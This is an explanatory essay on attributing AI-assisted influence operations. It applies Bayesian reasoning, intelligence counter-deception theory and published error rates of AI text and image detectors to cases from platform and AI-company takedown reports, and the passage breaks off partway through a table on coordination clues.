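# Attributing AI-generated influence operations with intelligence methods for detecting deception

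## What an attribution claims and who is able to make one

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. States, parties and companies ran such operations long before language models existed, and now also use AI to write posts, generate images and create fake authors. Attribution is a reasoned judgment about who carried out an operation and, separately, who ordered or paid for it. Much of the public evidence comes from takedown reports, in which a platform or an AI company describes accounts it has removed, presents some of its evidence and says where it thinks the accounts came from.

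OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who entered a single prompt and got back seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One account had more than 600,000 followers, and its tweet drew over 150,000 views; another had 827 followers, and its tweet drew 57. OpenAI tied the user to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, though none of the six X accounts declared any link to it. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from ChatGPT to X. One team may have run everything, but the user had also asked for a translation of a list of services Rybar could offer clients, which included running X accounts, so a paying customer may have been behind some of the six.

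The seven tweets are generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video produced by an AI model. The operators are the people who run the accounts and produce the content, and the sponsor is the state, company or person they work for. In the Rybar case, OpenAI observed an operator producing content, but whether anyone sponsored those tweets is unknown. A persona is an invented identity under which an operator posts. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) gives the example of Ervin B. Hoskins, a supposed freelance writer whose column about the war with Iran ran in a small Florida newspaper. He was one of seven fictitious authors in an Iran-based operation.

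Published definitions differ on whether the content must be false. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, adopts a definition that requires false or consciously distorted information and a political intention to cause harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) requires only a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics by people who conceal their identity or intentions. This looser test fits the cases better. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a supposed research centre. The operators forged leaked documents, but much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently worked in good faith and did not know who employed them. A definition that requires falsehood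 would miss most of that output.

### Five claims in one phrase

A headline about "an Iranian state AI campaign" bundles together five claims:

- **Generation:** an AI model produced the content.
- **Coordination:** the accounts are fake and act together.
- **Location:** the operators sit in a given country.
- **Organisation:** the operators belong to a particular company, agency or group.
- **State direction:** a government directed the work.

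They get harder to prove roughly in that order, and evidence for one is often no evidence at all for the next.

The best evidence that AI generated a post is a match between the post and a text in an AI company's records, which is what OpenAI had for the six tweets. A company can only make that match for its own models. In another case from the same report, a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. At the end of that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was plainly the same campaign. OpenAI then found a matching hashtag and memes online, but the material did not appear to come from its models. The campaign seems to have been real, but OpenAI's records could not show which model, if any, made its content. Showing that AI generated a post also doesn't prove much by itself,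 since many honest people write their posts with ChatGPT.

Investigators can detect coordination from the timing of posts and from account histories. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), from a company that investigates online manipulation, describes more than 50 X accounts created on 6 and 7 September 2026. Each posted once, in bursts timed to the second, during three waves between 7 and 9 October. Over 1,000 further accounts, most of them created on 5 October, then pushed those posts into unrelated conversations. Fifty unconnected people would not post this way by chance, so the pattern is evidence of coordination, whether a person or a model wrote the posts and whether the team behind them was in Moscow or Manila.

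For location, the most instructive case is "Trolling Stone", OpenAI's name for an operation concerning Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. ChatGPT users very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay produced articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish, many of them defending Rudnev, for Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets. Facebook's transparency settings listed managers in the same three countries. The evidence of location was therefore good, and came from two companies, but it revealed almost nothing about the sponsor. The activity in Pakistan was connected to a for-hire actor, and somebody had sent the user there instructions that included a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account. OpenAI did not say who wanted the posts or who paid for them.

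Attributing an operation to a named organisation requires evidence that links the operators to that organisation specifically. Alethea judges "with high confidence" that its network belongs to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation run by two companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura. Synchronised posting is not enough to support that judgment, because anyone can synchronise posts. The amplification method, which Alethea first documented in Doppelgänger activity in 2024, is stronger evidence, although a rival could copy that too. OpenAI was more cautious about the Latin American research centre. According to Antoniuk, the company saw signs of a connection to a Russian organisation known as Politology or La Compania but did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor.

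Reports are least careful in their wording when they claim that a state directed an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covered both the research centre and the Iranian journalists. For the Iranian operation, the company found Persian prompts, VPN connections (which disguise a user's location) and accounts that appeared to originate in Iran, but it identified no responsible person or organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) nonetheless presented the findings as an example of how "state actors" exploit AI tools. That may well be right about Iran, but it is a guess from context that a reader of the newspaper would take for a finding.

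Some of the ambiguity comes from the companies' own wording. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* uses "PRC-linked" in its title, but its text describes accounts "likely originating from China". "PRC-linked" can mean linked to the government of the People's Republic of China or merely to the place. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, had already criticised undefined labels such as "Kremlin-backed", which leave the nature and extent of government involvement unclear. Separate legal tests determine how much involvement makes a state responsible.

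Keeping the claims apart matters because uncertainty compounds when they are combined. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that the operators are in Iran. If they are, the investigator is 70% sure that they belong to a certain company, and if they do, 60% sure that the government directed the work. The probability that all three claims hold is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 40%.

### Two audiences for the deception

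An influence operation deceives its audience about who is speaking. It may also deceive the investigator about who is responsible, and either deception can fail without the other.

For example, 53 articles, many of them on African news websites, appeared under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", a persona who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's national research archive and the Bergen library and found no trace of him. His photograph also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile. Any editor could have exposed the fake doctorate in an afternoon, but that would not have revealed who invented Godsin. To investigate that, OpenAI relied mostly on material readers could not see, such as Russian-language instructions that the ChatGPT user attributed to a manager. Those instructions point only to the person directly above the user, who could as easily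 run a marketing firm as a government office.

The Russian operators in OpenAI's August 2026 report told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian, which helps deceive both American readers and investigators. A VPN is mainly used to evade investigators or the AI company's access rules. A false flag, meaning evidence planted so that an operation is blamed on someone else, is intended to mislead whoever makes the attribution. Intelligence services have long practised counter-deception, the analysis meant to find out whether an opponent is hiding or faking evidence. Their methods mainly address deception of investigators.

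People inside an operation can also be deceived by it. An investigator who interviewed the Latin American centre's staff would have heard them sincerely but wrongly describe their work as an independent research project.

### Who attributes, and from what

Four groups publish attributions, and each works from a different part of the evidence. An AI company has the prompts and drafts but usually has to search the open web to find where the text was posted. A platform can see the account that posted the text and its technical traces, but not the prompt. Governments can add secret intelligence but seldom publish the details. Journalists and independent researchers mostly rely on public material, much of which disappears after a takedown. Pamment and Smith, who wrote before AI companies began publishing attributions, concluded that few analysts, if any, have both access to the full range of data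 and the freedom to explore it.

Investigators sometimes combine evidence held by different organizations. OpenAI began its investigation of the Godsin articles after a lead from Meta, which owns Facebook. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that "Michael Harrison", another of the seven Iranian personas, had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, about seven months before OpenAI published its findings. AI companies also need each other's evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before, a link that neither company could have made from its own records alone.

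Sharing means that many attributions have a single origin. Of the 59 research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited somebody else's, ten added evidence to an outside attribution and four made none. Researchers often started from a platform's conclusion and tried to reconstruct it from public material, without the technical data behind it. Pamment and Smith also note that commercial and geopolitical worries can affect a company's decision to name anyone. A company may also have an interest in naming someone. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) connected one of the two networks to accounts that were likely spreading false claims about ChatGPT's security, so the company was investigating people who seemed to be attacking it. That does not make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to want somebody else to check it.

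### How much a clue should move the judgment

Investigators rarely get proof. They get clues, and need a way to say how far each should shift their opinion. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, does this:

**prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds**

The prior odds express how probable a hypothesis was before the clue turned up. They should start from the base rate, which is how common such cases are before the investigator considers any particular evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the clue if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. The posterior odds express how probable the hypothesis is after the investigator takes the clue into account. Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 75%.

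One case in OpenAI's February report can serve as a worked example, although it looks more like an attempt to recruit American officials and analysts than an influence operation. Some ChatGPT users drafted emails for a consulting firm that claimed to be in Hong Kong. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of mainland China, rather than the Traditional characters typical of Hong Kong. Suppose that one in four such firms is really run from the mainland and the rest from Hong Kong, so the prior odds of a mainland operator are 1 to 3. Suppose too that 90% of mainland operators would type Simplified characters, against 10% of operators in Hong Kong. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9, and the posterior odds are 9 to 3, which is a 75% probability that the firm is run from the mainland. If only one in ten such firms were run from the mainland, the prior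 odds would be 1 to 9 and the same clue would raise the probability only to 50%.

OpenAI also observed that the users were mostly active during mainland business hours. Hong Kong keeps the same time as the mainland, so this clue has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds between the two. It would shift the odds considerably if the rival hypothesis were a team in Europe, because the strength of a clue depends on which explanations are being compared.

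Deception weakens a clue by raising the bottom half of the ratio, the chance of seeing that clue if someone else ran the operation. Anyone who can write Chinese can deliberately switch to Simplified characters. If 45% of Hong Kong operators would use them, some out of habit and some to pass for mainlanders, the ratio drops from 9 to 2 and the probability from 75% to 40%. Clues that a forger is unlikely to think of are more reliable. OpenAI's August report gives an example from an English article on German politics, which used the phrase "the Svetofor coalition", leaving a Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated.

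Base rates are the weak point here, because nobody has a census of influence operations. The available figures are shares of what investigators have published. In Pamment and Smith's sample, actors in Russia were the most frequently attributed, at 49%, followed by those in Iran at 12%. Three American organisations wrote half of the reports, frequently on leads from platforms, and if everyone looks hardest for Russians, then Russians will be over-represented among the operators they find. An investigator who takes 49% as the starting point for a new case builds any such bias into the conclusion.

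If clues are independent under each hypothesis, they can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios, so ratios of 9 and 4 combine to 36. A platform's attribution and a research report that repeats it are not independent. If the researchers would have repeated the platform's conclusion whether or not it was correct, their report has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

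## Why deception usually works and what gives it away

Likelihood ratios measure how far a clue should move an investigator's judgment. People seldom reason this way unaided, and deceivers exploit that. Most of the theory about this comes from wartime and Cold War cases. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) defines deception as the deliberate misrepresentation of reality to gain a competitive advantage. The deceiver wants the target to believe something false and act on it in a way that benefits the deceiver, so changing the belief alone achieves little. By this standard, a false flag that fools one analyst has still failed if the published report names the right operator.

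A deceiver can mislead the target into being certain of something false, or merely confuse it. Germany misled Stalin before invading the Soviet Union in June 1941 by passing off the build-up on the border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain and by exploiting his expectation that an ultimatum would come first. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies created confusion by threatening invasions from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean, which helped to keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them more in France. A false flag is an attempt to mislead, but an operator who only wants to escape blame can settle for confusion. A report that calls the origin unclear may therefore give that operator the result they wanted.

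### Heuer's argument

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, used experimental psychology to explain why deception works so often. He conceded that laboratory results may not carry over to real intelligence work. He checked this by discussing the results with experienced analysts in training courses, who broadly agreed that the same processes affected their work. That is fairly weak support, since people in a class about bias are primed to find it.

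The vaguer the evidence, the more an observer's expectations shape what they see in it, and intelligence analysts mostly work with vague evidence. A deceiver therefore finds it far easier to strengthen a belief the target already holds than to replace it. In Heuer's most extreme example, from the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of several German agents it had turned, so that the others would look more trustworthy. However blatantly he acted under British direction, the Germans kept believing he was loyal. Online, a forger who wants to shift blame would do best to frame whichever country investigators already suspect. That is often Russia, so clues pointing there need at least as much checking as clues pointing somewhere surprising.

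Early impressions persist. Heuer cites an experiment in which people who had first seen a blurred image remained worse at recognising it after it became clearer. Analysts are in the same position because they start on a problem when the evidence is least clear. New information then arrives in pieces too small to change anyone's mind. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, American analysts admitted that they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had never systematically considered the accumulated evidence. Once a judgment is in writing, the analyst's organisation also has a stake in it. Heuer suggests rethinking the problem while ignoring all earlier judgments, though he admits that no experiment shows this works. In an online investigation, the first label often comes from a tip or a hashtag, so it would make sense at some point to give the whole file to someone who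 has not heard the label.

The order of the evidence matters for the same reason. A deceiver who has to change the target's mind should open with something strong and obvious and quickly follow it with supporting material. If the deceiver saves the dramatic item for last, the target may already have forgotten or misread the rest. An investigator who receives a spectacular clue on the first day and several neat confirmations by the end of the week should find out who controlled the timing.

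People trust a small body of consistent evidence more than a large body with some contradictions. This is often a mistake, because a few items can easily agree by chance, just as a fair coin can land heads three times in a row. This tendency also gives deceivers a reason to control as many channels as possible, so that nothing contradicts their story. Generating content with AI makes it especially easy to produce evidence that agrees. Fifty accounts that all make the same Russian-sounding mistake may be fifty outputs of one prompt, so an investigator should count them as one clue.

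People also tend to either reject a doubtful item completely or accept it and forget that it was doubtful. Three independent items that are each 80% reliable have only about a 51% chance of all being true, but an investigator who has accepted each of them as "probably right" will feel much surer than that. Investigators should therefore keep track of any doubts about a screenshot or a location reading and account for them in the conclusion.

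Missing evidence is harder still to handle. In one experiment, psychologists gave some people a full diagram of what could go wrong in a system and gave others a diagram with parts left out. Even experts failed to notice gaps that should have been obvious. Deceivers therefore risk less by leaving something out than by showing something false. Heuer advises asking what the enemy's plan would make visible, how likely one would be to see it, and what follows from not seeing it. For example, a network run by a government agency might post less on that country's public holidays. An investigator who finds no such dip in months of posting records should lower the estimated probability that the agency runs the network a little.

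Finally, evidence keeps influencing people after it has been discredited. Experimenters asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fictitious ones, then told them at random that they were good or bad at it. Even after learning that the feedback was random, both participants and observers kept their impressions of how well the participants had done. One possible reason is that evidence prompts people to work out a causal explanation, which still seems plausible after the evidence is discredited. An investigator who removes a forged document from the case file therefore also has to identify the judgments that relied on it and make them again.

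### Whaley's battles

Heuer draws his historical support from Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), a collection of cases from the First World War to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Heuer reports that Whaley examined 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception, that deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and that 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. No attacker had perfect security. The victims had some warning every time and explained it away.

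In ten other cases, the enemy received detailed attack plans beforehand. Five were fake and five were real plans that had leaked. The enemy believed all five fakes and rejected four of the five real plans, so it was right once out of ten. Someone guessing by coin toss would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

The way Whaley found his cases explains some of these numbers. Only six were already labelled as deception when he found them. About halfway through his research, he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise, and then sought confirmation from independent sources. This is a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it mostly finds the ones that worked, because a deception that fools nobody produces no surprise and gives historians less reason to write about it.

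This problem is worse for the ten plans. If a defender obtains a real plan and believes it, the attack usually surprises nobody, so the battle is unlikely to enter a collection of surprises and deceptions. Most of the real plans in the collection would therefore be ones that defenders rejected, even if commanders generally judged real plans correctly. The five successful fabrications are somewhat better evidence, though five is a very small sample.

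We also cannot tell from the 79% whether exploiting preconceptions helps without knowing the success rate of deceptions that went against them. If both percentages refer to the same cases, at most 9% failed while 21% did not exploit preconceptions, so more than half of that 21% must have succeeded anyway.

Deception has worked many times despite leaks and warnings, but how often it works is unknown. The success rate of online operations is also unknown, because takedown reports cover only operations that somebody caught, and a perfectly successful false flag would appear in them as an ordinary attribution to the wrong country.

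### Seeing deception that is not there

The four rejected plans are examples of the opposite error, in which an analyst mistakes something genuine for a trick. Israeli military intelligence also made this error in November 1977. It judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack, but he was coming to talk.

Heuer gives several reasons for this error. Successful deceptions are memorable, so people overestimate how common they are. People also prefer plans to accidents as explanations, so they see a foreign government's behaviour as centrally directed when it may be the result of a blunder, a misunderstood order or a bargain between rival offices. And they attribute what others do to character, while excusing their own side by its circumstances. CIA specialists on the Soviet Union tended to attribute Chinese behaviour to the nature of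 the Chinese and Soviet behaviour to the situation, while the agency's China specialists did the reverse. An analyst who believes the enemy is devious by nature can explain nearly everything it does as deception. This suggests trying the boring explanation first in online cases, because an operator working to a daily quota of posts, like the one in Pakistan, will make plenty of mistakes that have no hidden purpose.

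The best-known case is Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States in 1964 and said the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin. Some CIA officers concluded that Moscow had sent him to mislead them, and the agency held him in isolation for about three years. It eventually accepted him as genuine, although some of the officers involved never did.

Heuer cites the suspicion that the defector Nosenko was a plant as an example of one that almost nothing can refute. If a suspected plant's information checks out, Moscow is assumed to have supplied it to build up his credibility, and if it doesn't, he is assumed to be lying. This reasoning violates Bayes' rule. Suppose that any given claim would check out 80% of the time if the defector were genuine and 70% of the time if he were a plant. A failed claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.20 =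 1.5 in favour of a plant, while a confirmed claim has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875, which makes a plant slightly less likely. Whatever the numbers, if one result counts for the theory, the other has to count against it. Likewise, an investigator who treats traces of Russian as evidence of Russian operators must accept that finding none, after a proper search, is some evidence against them. Good tradecraft may explain the absence, but an investigator who expects good tradecraft must also assign a lower probability to finding traces in the first place.

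Heuer had a personal stake in the Nosenko dispute. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared by 1975 that his position in it would block his career in CIA operations, and a neighbour then suggested that he join a unit that developed methods for political analysis. The CIA later wrote an internal study of the affair and at first planned to name none of its officers. It changed its mind because the decisions about Nosenko had not come from an agency acting as one body. Analysts who imagine the KGB or a troll farm as one body may overlook similar divisions there. If posts from one network contradict each other, the reason may be two managers who disagree.

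Being more suspicious does little to protect against deception. A magician's audience is already alert, and the magician uses that to direct its attention. An analyst who distrusts all the evidence has to fall back on preconceptions, and will probably dismiss as fake whatever does not fit them. Collecting more information often doesn't help either, because in experiments it generally made people more confident but no more accurate. Heuer makes an exception for highly diagnostic information, and in online investigations one platform record can sometimes settle a question. But a hundred more posts like those already collected will mostly add confidence. Heuer preferred to test several explanations against the same evidence, an idea he later developed into the analysis of competing hypotheses.

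### How fakes come apart

A faker has to hide something real and show something false, and seldom gets every detail of both right. Whaley and Busby built their congruity theory on this idea. The analyst looks for incongruities, details that do not fit with the rest. In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) value the theory because it identifies collection methods likely to reveal them. They note that analysts often miss an anomaly or blame it on a gap in the data or a processing error. A missing library record gave away "Dr Manuel Godsin", so an investigator should look for the traces a real person or newsroom would leave behind, instead of rereading the posts for something odd.

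Whaley's research is encouraging for people outside government. He held a top-secret clearance but never needed it for the book, which he finished before Britain and America began to open their files on wartime deception. The public clues he used included casualties that differed hugely between the two sides and results that greatly exceeded or fell short of expectations. The nearest online equivalent might be a post that reaches a vast audience even though the account behind it has hardly any followers. Such a post is only a reason to look further, since honest posts sometimes go viral.

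R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, developed what he called a theory of spoof unmasking. According to Stech and Elsässer, he advised examining an anomaly through several independent channels, such as photographs and intercepted signals, and at both finer and coarser resolution. A forger who has prepared for one channel may have neglected another. An investigator can do the same by comparing a persona's writing with its account history and photograph, and by examining both single posts and the whole network.

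Jones also compared the spread of the data with that of genuine data, because a forger may get the average right and the variation wrong. For example, a group of real office workers might begin posting at about nine each morning. Some days they start at ten to nine and other days at half past, they are late more often than early, and occasionally someone is ill. A program that starts at exactly nine every day has the right average but no variation. If the forger shifts each start time randomly by up to twenty minutes, the times vary, but they are early as often as late, unlike the real workers' times. An investigator who checks only the average hour of activity would miss both fakes. The test needs good data on how real people behave, and a forger who has the same data can imitate them.

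Another of Jones's methods was to make the enemy reveal more by creating a situation in which a real force and a fake one would have to act differently. An editor who doubts a freelance contributor can ask for a copy of a degree certificate or a phone call with a former colleague. A forger can fake those too, but each fake is another chance to make a mistake.

Stech and Elsässer distinguish local deception, which affects a single observation, from global deception, which an adversary coordinates. A photograph may show nothing because of fog or because the enemy laid smoke. An informant may invent a story because he wants more money or because he is a double agent. An analyst cannot tell which from one report. Over time, coordinated deception should produce a consistent pattern across many events and sources, and ordinary errors should not. One login from the wrong country probably comes from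 a traveller or a VPN, but faking the same country in logins, payments and working hours would take planning. Because the truth is also consistent, an investigator can use consistency to separate planned deception from noise, but still needs something like Jones's tests to separate it from an operator who really does live in that country.

Heuer points out that people who have spent months planning a deception overestimate how clear its message will be to the target, who may miss the planted clues or give weight to something the planners thought trivial. Forgers therefore have a reason to make planted evidence obvious. This makes an obvious clue somewhat more suspicious, though careless operators leave obvious clues too.

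### Exposing disinformation in public

Intelligence services mostly kept such findings to themselves. The main American precedent for publishing them is the Active Measures Working Group, a part-time interagency committee founded in 1981. "Active measures" was the Soviet term for covert influence work. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) reports that the group restricted itself to Soviet operations it could expose convincingly with unclassified or declassified information. The Wilson Center describes the group's method as "Report-Analyze-Publicize".

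Its most famous case began in 1983, when the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet Indian newspaper, claimed that the US military had created the AIDS virus as a weapon. The story stayed in minor publications until 1985, when an official Soviet weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, took it up. In 1987 alone, it appeared more than 40 times in the Soviet-controlled press, and media in over 80 countries repeated it in 30 languages. The group's report that year set out the factual and scientific errors in the story. Hardly anyone read the report until October, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev held up a heavily underlined copy in a meeting with US Secretary of State George Shultz, who had not read it himself. Gorbachev complained that it nourished hatred of the Soviet Union. Days later, the Soviet Union promised to disavow the AIDS story.

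Schoen and Lamb credit the group with helping to convince Gorbachev that such operations were counterproductive. The timing supports them, although Gorbachev had other reasons to want better relations with Washington. They also write that the group helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union, which seems exaggerated because the committee had no budget. Even the clear success came four years after the first article, and some of the Soviet stories were still circulating after the Soviet Union collapsed. Anyone who exposes an online campaign should expect the false claim to keep circulating for a long time.

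The group also depended on its parent agencies. Most of them decided in advance what their representatives could share, and a Secretary of State once moved to stop its publications, but Congress intervened and gave the task to another organisation. AI companies and platforms that publish takedown reports are likewise free to stop publishing them, so a month without reports is poor evidence that no operations took place.

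The group protected its credibility by publishing only what it could prove publicly, which is a good rule for anyone who accuses a foreign government. The rule also led it to choose cases it could probably prove. The AIDS story was comparatively easy to attribute because it appeared in an official Soviet newspaper, whereas an anonymous account on X doesn't identify its publisher. Investigators who apply the rule today can often show that a network is fake long before they can show who pays for it, and they should publish the first finding without hinting at who the funder might be.

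## Finding the campaign: generated content and coordination as clues

Investigators have to find a network before they can work out who runs it. Sometimes another company passes on a lead, as Meta did with the Godsin articles. Otherwise, investigators have to search very large numbers of accounts for content that seems AI-generated or for suspiciously similar behavior. Software does most of this searching, and its error rates determine how many innocent people become suspects.

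### Generated text

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites an accuracy of 50 to 52% for people trying to spot AI text, about the same as guessing. Automated detectors do much better on long passages. Many are language models trained on examples of human and AI writing, while others measure how predictable the words are. The detector gives each passage a score, and the user treats everything above a chosen threshold as AI text. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

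*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and on AI versions of the same passages. The best, Pangram, wrongly flagged as AI less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

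These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would do in an investigation, because Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the threshold that worked best on the passages they were testing. For Pangram, this ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, and an investigator with an unfamiliar kind of post wouldn't know which to use. Pangram still did well on longer passages at fixed thresholds. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors at their default settings on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the text that models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10 to 18%, and 24 to 29% for scientific writing.

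Influence operations often post short comments and work in many languages, and both make detectors less reliable. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) excluded LinkedIn posts of fewer than 50 words because they gave its detector too little text to score. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that tweets by off-the-shelf models given only a topic were completely detectable, but tweets by models with extra training on real tweets were much harder to detect. In Kazakh, according to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one freely available detector flagged 81.4% of human passages as machine-written and tended to rate human text as more likely to be machine-written than actual machine text.

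The error rate also depends on what counts as AI text. If someone drafts a post and ChatGPT polishes it, a detector's flag is correct under one definition and a false alarm under another. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even detectors trained to avoid false alarms, including Pangram, produced many under some definitions. Investigators mostly want to know whether the account holder is honest, which a flag doesn't show under either definition.

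### Images and provenance records

Image detectors do much worse on the kinds of pictures relevant to influence operations. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as supposed evidence of public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised detectors caught 27.6% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. One detector averaged 95% on eight older tests, where guessing would score 50%, but only 61% on this one. Small edits are especially hard to spot. In one case, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone.

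General-purpose AI models did better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs, a likelihood ratio of about 38. Part of this success came from reading text and using general knowledge. On 126 images that had circulated inside posts or collages, Gemini caught 78% with the surrounding material and 60% without it. Another model, Kimi, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. Such fact-checking is useful but may fail on a new image of an event the model has no information about. The collection contains only fakes that somebody had already documented, so the hardest ones to detect are probably missing.

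A provenance record lets investigators identify a generated image without guessing from its appearance, because the company that makes the image marks it. OpenAI uses C2PA metadata, which is a record attached to the file, and SynthID, a watermark hidden in the image itself. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company announced both marks for images in May, extended watermarks to audio in July and began to cover text in the European Union in October. OpenAI's instructions for developers show that a metadata check can return the issuer, the model and the time of generation. If a supposed news photograph has a generation time from the day before the event, the investigator has little need for a detector to show that it was generated.

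A missing mark is much weaker evidence. OpenAI warns that platforms, editing tools and file conversions can remove metadata. Watermarks should survive more of these changes, but The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures cover only its own products. An operator can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and no company can guarantee that its output carries a mark. Even a valid mark identifies only the tool, and honest users make marked images too, so investigators have to combine the mark with evidence about the account.

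### Why most alarms are false

Covert accounts are rare, and this spoils detectors that sound accurate. Take an illustrative platform with a million accounts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are covert. A detector catches 95% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It produces 9,500 correct alarms and 49,500 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are right. In odds form:

**1/99 × 0.95/0.05 = 19/99, or a probability of 16%**

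Catching every covert account would raise that share only from 16% to 17%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 66%, so an investigator choosing between detectors should usually compare false-alarm rates first. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, adding a second clue that was equally strong and independent of the first would raise the share from 16% to 78%.

The detector in this example looks for covert accounts, but text detectors look for AI-generated text, which is a much weaker clue. Suppose AI generated 90% of covert posts and 50% of ordinary posts. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8, so finding an AI-generated post raises an account's chance of being covert from 1% to only 1.8%. Even a perfect detector could not improve on that ratio. A human-written post would be more informative, because its ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2 cuts the odds that the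 account is covert to a fifth. But nobody has measured what share of covert posts AI generates, and operators who use AI for only some of their posts would pass this test with the rest.

The share of ordinary text that is AI-generated varies a lot by place and date. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, corrected for detector errors and estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share was rising by about eight percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses and local organisations. A newly invented local newspaper would probably be among the least linked sites, where AI text is most common.

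Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate of about 2.5% for Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT existed. If AI generated 90% of covert posts on both platforms, the likelihood ratio would be about 2 on LinkedIn and 36 on Reddit. A rule of thumb that worked on Reddit in 2023 may therefore be nearly useless today.

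AI use is also correlated with other behaviour that looks suspicious. Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million LinkedIn posts and compared the fifth of authors who used AI the most with the fifth who used it the least. The heavy users posted more often, and 5.6% of their posts asked readers to share, compared with 2.2% of the light users' posts. Because these clues are correlated, an investigator who finds AI text, frequent posting and appeals for shares in one account would exaggerate the case against it by multiplying their likelihood ratios. AI scores were also higher among authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain, so a filter for AI text would flag people in the first three countries more often.

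### Accounts that move together

Because honest people use AI too, investigators look for relationships between accounts. It is hard to say how well this works on real platforms, because the known campaigns are mostly the ones that somebody caught. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added fictional campaigns to real data from 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. A language model wrote all the campaign posts, which pushed invented stories, such as one about a relief group diverting aid convoys, and were hidden among ordinary posts.

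They then tried five ways of finding the campaign channels. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Clue | What counts as a match | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same text within an hour | Copied posts: 1.00 | Paraphrased posts: 0.36–0.53 |
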